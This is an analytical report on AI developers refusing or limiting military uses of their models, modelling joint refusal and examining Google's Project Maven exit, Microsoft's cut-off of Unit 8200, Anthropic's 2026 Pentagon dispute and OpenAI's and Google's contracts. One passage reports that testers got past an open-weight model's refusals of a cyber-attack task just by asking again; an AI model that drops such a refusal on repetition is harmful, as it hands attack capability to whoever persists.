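All of these estimates are below the 12 months in the original example, but a joint refusal still works at any lag above 3.6 months. Only one estimate is lower than that, and it dates from 2025. The Pentagon might well also object to GLM-5.2 on security grounds, because it comes from a Chinese company. If the Pentagon had to use a weaker model instead, a joint refusal would set it back further than these estimates suggest.

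The formula also understates how much a military loses from a long refusal, because it counts no loss after a substitute matches the model that the developer withdrew. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which the military can't have either. A military that relied on open-weight models would stay several months behind, and keep losing something every month, for as long as the refusal lasted.

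### Adding retaliation and precedent

So far the developer in the example has had nothing to lose except the contract. Suppose the contract earns it 20 and it would give up as much as 50 to keep the restriction, so it refuses to drop it. Now suppose the government can also impose a penalty of 200, and the developer thinks there is a 25% chance that it will. The expected loss from refusing rises to 20 + 0.25 × 200, or 70, which is more than 50, so the developer gives in. The government may never have to impose the penalty, which would also hurt the government because its contractors would lose the product.

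The military may also fear setting a precedent. If it accepts one developer's restriction, others may ask for their own. Call the cost of this p. The military then accepts a restriction only if

g × m + s > 150 + p

If p is 250, the right-hand side is 400, so even the joint refusal fails, because it would cost the military only 360. The Pentagon seems to care about precedent. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", and an exception for one company would have weakened that rule. He later told Anthropic that its rivals would never hold "any veto power" over his department.

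If developers refuse jointly, a government has less reason to threaten them with exclusion and more reason to compel supply. Excluding one developer does the military little harm if others can replace it, but excluding all of them would leave it with no leading model. Compelling supply would be fairly simple if the restriction existed only in the contract, because the developer would not have to change the model. If the developer had trained the model to refuse certain tasks, the government would need the developer to retrain it, which would probably take some cooperation from the engineers.

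### Should developers refuse together?

Just Security published a case for joint refusal by AI developers shortly before Anthropic's deadline in February 2026. There are only a few leading AI models, so their developers have leverage over the Pentagon, but only if they act together. If a rival steps in whenever one developer refuses, the Pentagon and other powerful customers will learn that pressure works. The companies' public safety commitments, including those unrelated to the military, will also lose credibility.

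The same article gives developers a more selfish reason to hold out. A company that lets the military use its model for all "lawful purposes" can't check how the model is used, and may still be blamed if something goes badly wrong. Facebook's reputation suffered for years after people used it to incite violence in Myanmar.

The bargaining example supports the central claim, since the same restriction fails when one developer demands it and succeeds when most do. It also shows why an alliance of developers would be hard to maintain. While the developers are united, the military's best choice is to accept the restriction at a cost of 150. If one developer leaves and brings the military's cost back down to 100, the military could pay that developer nearly 50 above its normal price and still be better off. Investors who join a group engagement have less reason to leave, because they don't lose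 a contract by signing a letter to a retailer. An agreement among competitors about whom to supply may also break competition law.

Scott Rutter, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, argues against withdrawal in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He says that when American companies opt out of defence work, it passes to foreign developers or to domestic competitors with weaker commitments. OpenAI completed its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Rutter adds that China's military is investing in the same capabilities without equivalent ethical limits.

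AISI's tests strengthen this argument as it applies to a joint refusal. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, sometimes refused a cyber task, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with this model, compared with about $85 with a closed model of similar or greater ability. If the most careful developers all withdrew, a military might end up with a model that has hardly any working safeguards, although the military could add its own.

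Rutter's argument is weaker on what the careful developer achieves by staying. If the developer must drop its contractual limits to stay, and can't see how the military uses the model, it can influence that use only through how it trains the model and the advice it gives. Staying then helps if the developer's model makes fewer mistakes than a replacement would with the same users, or if officers listen to its engineers. Both are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either. The replacement supplier may also set limits. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's main red lines, though Dorsey and colleagues think the reported wording of OpenAI's contract leaves the Pentagon more room for interpretation.

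Neither Rutter nor Dorsey and colleagues want companies to settle the matter. Rutter proposes a standing panel of technologists, commanders, lawyers and civil society groups that would set binding standards, including how much human control a lethal strike requires. Dorsey and colleagues want binding international rules. They regard a company's restrictions as a useful extra precaution, but not a substitute for a state's legal duty to review new weapons. If either proposal succeeded, developers would have less reason to bargain over these limits one contract at a time. Until then, contracts may be the only way for anyone outside government to insist on them.

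### Predictions

The bargaining example is based partly on the Anthropic dispute, so an independent test of it has to use other cases. The comparison with investors and lenders suggests what to look for in them.

1. A developer that refuses alone will lose the contract, and the use it objects to will go ahead, if rivals already have clearance. It would count against this if a military accepted a costly restriction from one developer while cleared rivals offered to supply it without one.
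2. Militaries will mostly accept restrictions that repeat existing law or their own policy. A contract that stopped a military from doing something it was already doing, or had firm plans to do, would be evidence to the contrary.
3. A military will accept a limit more readily if it can present the limit as its own policy than if it appears to be giving way to a supplier. This would be wrong if militaries openly granted such demands about as often as they adopted the same limits themselves.
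4. When a military breaks a contractual limit on a classified system, the developer will usually find out from journalists, staff or the military itself, if it finds out at all. The prediction fails if developers regularly detect such breaches through their own monitoring.
5. A joint refusal will seldom last, because the first developer to leave it can expect a reward. If several leading developers held to the same costly limit for a year, and the government neither replaced them nor forced them to supply it, the case for joint refusal would be much stronger than the lending studies suggest.

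## What happened when AI suppliers refused or negotiated?

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each refused to let a military use their technology for certain purposes. In 2026, OpenAI and Google accepted terms that Anthropic had turned down. The cases differ in who asked for the change, what the supplier stood to lose and how easily the customer could switch suppliers.

### Google leaves Project Maven

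The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, because its drones recorded far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles. After the public learned of Google's role in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

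Refusing cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, or about 0.007% of its parent company's $137 billion revenue that year. Executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, which was still only about 0.2% of that revenue. Engineers who could build such systems were scarce and rivals wanted to hire them, and Broccardo and colleagues expect workers to have the most influence under those conditions. Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, but it said it lacked some of the required certifications, so it may not have given up much.

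The Pentagon had alternatives too. Other contractors were already working on Maven when Google left, and Palantir, a software company that had long sold to intelligence agencies, took over the leading role. The military continued the work on a much larger scale. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

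Outsiders can't tell whether Google's departure delayed Maven, or whether the system would have been designed more carefully if Google had stayed. The protest may have influenced the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which call for human judgement and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An advisory board chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had drafted them. The Pentagon might have adopted similar principles anyway, since other governments and companies were writing their own at the time.

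In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The pledge was company policy, so Google could drop it without anyone else's agreement. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague defended the new principles by pointing to global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

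### Microsoft cuts off Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence agency. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped it prepare air strikes in Gaza. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli contracts for months, and a few later occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith.

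Microsoft had already said in May that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people, although it admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August reports, it ordered a new review, which examined Microsoft's business records but not the unit's data. On 25 September, Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He acknowledged that the journalists had information Microsoft could not get, because it promises customers not to look at their content.

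Like Google, Microsoft could afford to refuse. It cut off certain services to one Israeli military unit but kept its other business with the military. Microsoft's terms ban mass surveillance of civilians by any customer, so it could present the decision as applying an existing rule rather than taking a side in the war.

Microsoft ran the servers, but it took seven weeks after the first reports to cut the unit off. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. It isn't publicly known whether the data reached Amazon or whether the unit lost any capability in the move. If the unit lost none, Microsoft ended its own involvement without reducing the surveillance.

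### Anthropic keeps two restrictions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best documented of the three refusals because of its court records. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses".

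Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on defence work. Its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and it kept only its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out.

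Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026, during these talks, that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". The order was part of a strategy, quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, that included the claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Anthropic's attempts to be flexible sometimes counted against it. According to Michael, the company said at a meeting on 4 December that it could grant exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time to ask. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

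Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against the company.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day. According to the district court, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices on 5 March to remove Claude within 180 days.

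### What did the government object to?

Michael explained the government's reasons in a four-page memo. It said Anthropic could change the model's behaviour, insisted on limits that went beyond the law, and had aired the dispute in the press. One of Anthropic's executives had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude during a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to media accounts Anthropic gave the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

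Michael wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The episode is awkward for any supplier that can't see how a military uses its model, because asking the contractor is one of the few ways to find out, and the Pentagon treated the question as a threat.

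AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Two of the three appeals judges took a similar view. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges answered that it trains every new version of Claude and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. They also worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

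Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, so she read "manipulation" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She added that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority's argument is strongest on uncertainty, because a commander in the middle of a raid should not have to wonder whether a supplier reads the contract differently. It explains less well why Anthropic was a special risk. Every developer retrains its models, and one that accepts "any lawful use" can still change how its next version behaves. The government also conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

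The law also required the Pentagon to notify Anthropic before excluding it, unless the matter was urgent. The majority decided that any mistake here did no harm, because Anthropic got the supporting documents on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

### Was the penalty for refusing, or for refusing in public?

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the district court's reading of the older, narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". But the two courts disagree about why the government acted.

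In the California case, Judge Rita Lin based her finding of retaliation partly on the timing. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a top secret clearance. Nobody on record had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the cause was the refused contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy.

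The courts' disagreement matters to any developer thinking of refusing. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have lost only the contract by refusing quietly, and perhaps not even that, given Michael's email. The appeals court's account implies that keeping quiet would not have helped. The timing and tone of the announcements support Lin's account. But the Pentagon had already ordered "any lawful use" terms for every supplier, so it probably would have dropped Anthropic in some way whatever Amodei told reporters. Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

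Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court, accusing the majority of giving the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Other technology companies also have reason to worry. The trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

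Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the appeal. One came partly from investors, including, according to the D.C. Circuit docket, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder group that began in the campaign against apartheid. Investors who objected to military uses of AI had mostly failed to win votes at Alphabet, but in this case they could support a supplier that had already refused.

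### How hard was Claude to replace?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon kept using Claude, which the order allowed during a six-month phase-out. In March, after OpenAI had made a deal for classified work, Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* reported that Claude was still deeply embedded in military work and would take time to replace.

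Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in calling its product a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI purchases in wartime.

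The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. Google signed its own classified deal in late April, and in May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with several other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia. Moving existing work off Claude took months. The 180-day deadline for removing it fell at the start of September, and it isn't publicly known how completely Pentagon offices met it. There is also no public measurement of how well the replacements did the same work compared with Claude.

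Anthropic's position may have improved more because of a new model than because of the company's arguments. On 7 April the company announced a project to use its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. According to news reports cited by the district court, the space agency NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model within weeks. Amodei also met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together.

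This fits the bargaining example, in which a developer's influence depends on how much the customer loses each month without its model. It also shows that a government may not act as one customer. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of Anthropic in September, "They've done what we asked." The next day, Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk.

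### What did the dispute cost Anthropic?

In February 2026, Anthropic said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of that revenue. This share is small, though it is a hundred times the share Google gave up by leaving Maven.

Anthropic told the district court that the government's measures might also cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. Outside defence, one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Investors also contacted Anthropic with concerns. By September, according to Reuters, Anthropic was saying that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in business and had damaged its reputation before its planned sale of shares.

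Yet Anthropic kept growing very fast. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on the weekend after the break with the Pentagon, and by April the company's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. Demand for AI that writes code probably explains most of that growth. The designation could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars even if the company doubled in size, because nobody can observe what it would have earned otherwise. The dispute may also have attracted some customers and engineers who approved of its refusal.

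Anthropic's experience is therefore a poor guide for a smaller developer. A company that depended on defence contractors for most of its revenue could have gone bankrupt before either court ruled.

### What did OpenAI and Google agree to?

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February. It published parts of the wording and amended them within days, after Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Google has not published its contract, but The Information, a technology news site, reported some of the terms in April.

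| Developer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Who enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | The Pentagon has to comply, because Anthropic can't see the use |
| OpenAI (as published) | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software and has cleared staff involved |
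| Google (as reported) | The model "should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | The same wording as for weapons | Google can't veto lawful decisions and must help change safety settings on request |

The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons. A system that passed the Pentagon's review would therefore satisfy the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract but violate Anthropic's contract. OpenAI argues that its contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting the directive. But this doesn't prevent uses the directive already allows.

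OpenAI's amended surveillance clause goes further, barring the use of its model to monitor Americans with location records and other personal data bought from companies. American agencies can buy this data without a warrant, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has acknowledged doing so. Critics noted that the clause covers only "intentional" surveillance, which could still allow the use of information about Americans that the Pentagon collects while looking for something else.

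In an internal memo that became public in March, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI's arrangement does have one advantage over his. OpenAI runs the model itself, so it can block some requests and may notice patterns of misuse. But many requests that serve banned uses look ordinary. An office planning staff transport and an office tracking protesters could both ask the model to compare a list of names with a set of addresses.

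Google's reported terms seem to be the weakest. "Should not" is looser than "will not", and whoever decides what counts as appropriate oversight, usually the Pentagon if Google can't veto a decision, effectively decides what the clause allows. The duty to adjust safety settings could also weaken limits that Google built into the model.

### Critics inside the companies

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal in March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

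At Google, about 250 research staff petitioned Dean in late February to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's two red lines. The New York Times reported on the petition in *Google Workers Seek ‘Red Lines’ on Military A.I., Echoing Anthropic* (2026). A Google DeepMind research scientist then wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could offer the Pentagon. Senior policy staff received it, but Google signed without adopting it, and the scientist left the company. In April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work.

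Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026, partly because far fewer of them signed the second time. Google had become less tolerant of protest, and had fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over its contract with the Israeli government. Google also had more to lose. In 2018 it risked a small contract, and the government did not threaten to punish it for leaving. By April 2026 its managers had seen what happened to Anthropic, and they had a much larger cloud business with customers who also sold to the Pentagon.

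The 2018 staff also made the simpler request that Google let one contract expire, and anyone could check whether it had. In 2026 many of the critics accepted that Google would sell to the Pentagon and wanted particular limits in the contract. Managers could agree with them in principle, sign a clause with softer wording and say that they had listened.

### What can a supplier see?

Early in the Iran war, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. The military was using Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, to help choose targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*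 (2026).

In June Amodei said that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). His answer is consistent with the district court's finding that Anthropic can't read the prompts Pentagon staff type.

Even if Claude helped select the school, the strike would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's terms. The terms barred lethal autonomous warfare, and an officer who approved a target after seeing an AI system's suggestion would count as a human in control. They did not require the officer to spend a minimum amount of time checking the target. A developer that cares about such mistakes would need terms on how people review the model's output and a way to find out whether people follow them.

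The case also weakens one argument for staying, that a careful supplier can improve how a military uses its product. Suppliers improve a product by studying its failures, but three months later Amodei could not say whether this was one of Claude's failures, and the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

### How did the predictions do?

Only the Maven and Unit 8200 cases test the predictions independently. The 2026 agreements belong to the same episode as the Anthropic dispute, which helped shape those predictions.

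A developer that refuses alone was expected to lose the work without stopping the objectionable use, provided that rivals with security clearance were available. Project Maven fits this expectation well. The Unit 8200 case probably does too, but that depends on anonymous accounts of where the data went. Neither supplier held out for a restriction and kept the work it had objected to.

The 2026 agreements mostly support the prediction that militaries accept limits that repeat existing law or their own policy. OpenAI's weapons clause repeats such rules almost exactly. Its ban on monitoring Americans with purchased data is a partial exception, because the Pentagon gave up a legal practice that one of its agencies had used. The Pentagon may have given up little in practice, because OpenAI said that its agreement did not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, which are the most likely to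 want such data.

OpenAI's deal also fits the idea that a military prefers limits it can present as its own. Hours after rejecting Anthropic's two restrictions, the Pentagon accepted clauses in OpenAI's deal that covered the same two subjects but referred to the Pentagon's own rules. But OpenAI's first version was weaker as well as more tactful, and the administration was already angry with Anthropic. Any of these could explain why OpenAI got a contract and Anthropic got a designation. A better test would compare two suppliers that asked for identical limits and differed only in how they asked.

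Microsoft's case most clearly supports the prediction about detection. Microsoft learned of the surveillance from journalists, as Polaroid had learned of its distributor's sales to the South African government. But the prediction was about classified systems, and Microsoft's privacy promises, not secrecy rules, limited what it could see. OpenAI's arrangement could disprove the prediction if its cleared staff or software catch a breach that outsiders would have missed.

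The developers never jointly refused the Pentagon's terms, so the expectation that such a refusal would break down was not tested. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in February urging their companies to stand together with Anthropic. But xAI had already agreed to the terms, OpenAI signed within hours of the deadline, and Google followed two months later. This suggests that a joint refusal is hard to start.

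A handful of cases can't confirm or refute any of these predictions, and the way they became known makes them less representative. Google's and Microsoft's disputes became public through leaks, and Anthropic's because Amodei and Hegseth argued in public. The email in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" is known only because Anthropic sued. A military that quietly accepts a restriction has no reason to announce it, and neither does the supplier, so successful negotiations may be more common than the public record suggests.
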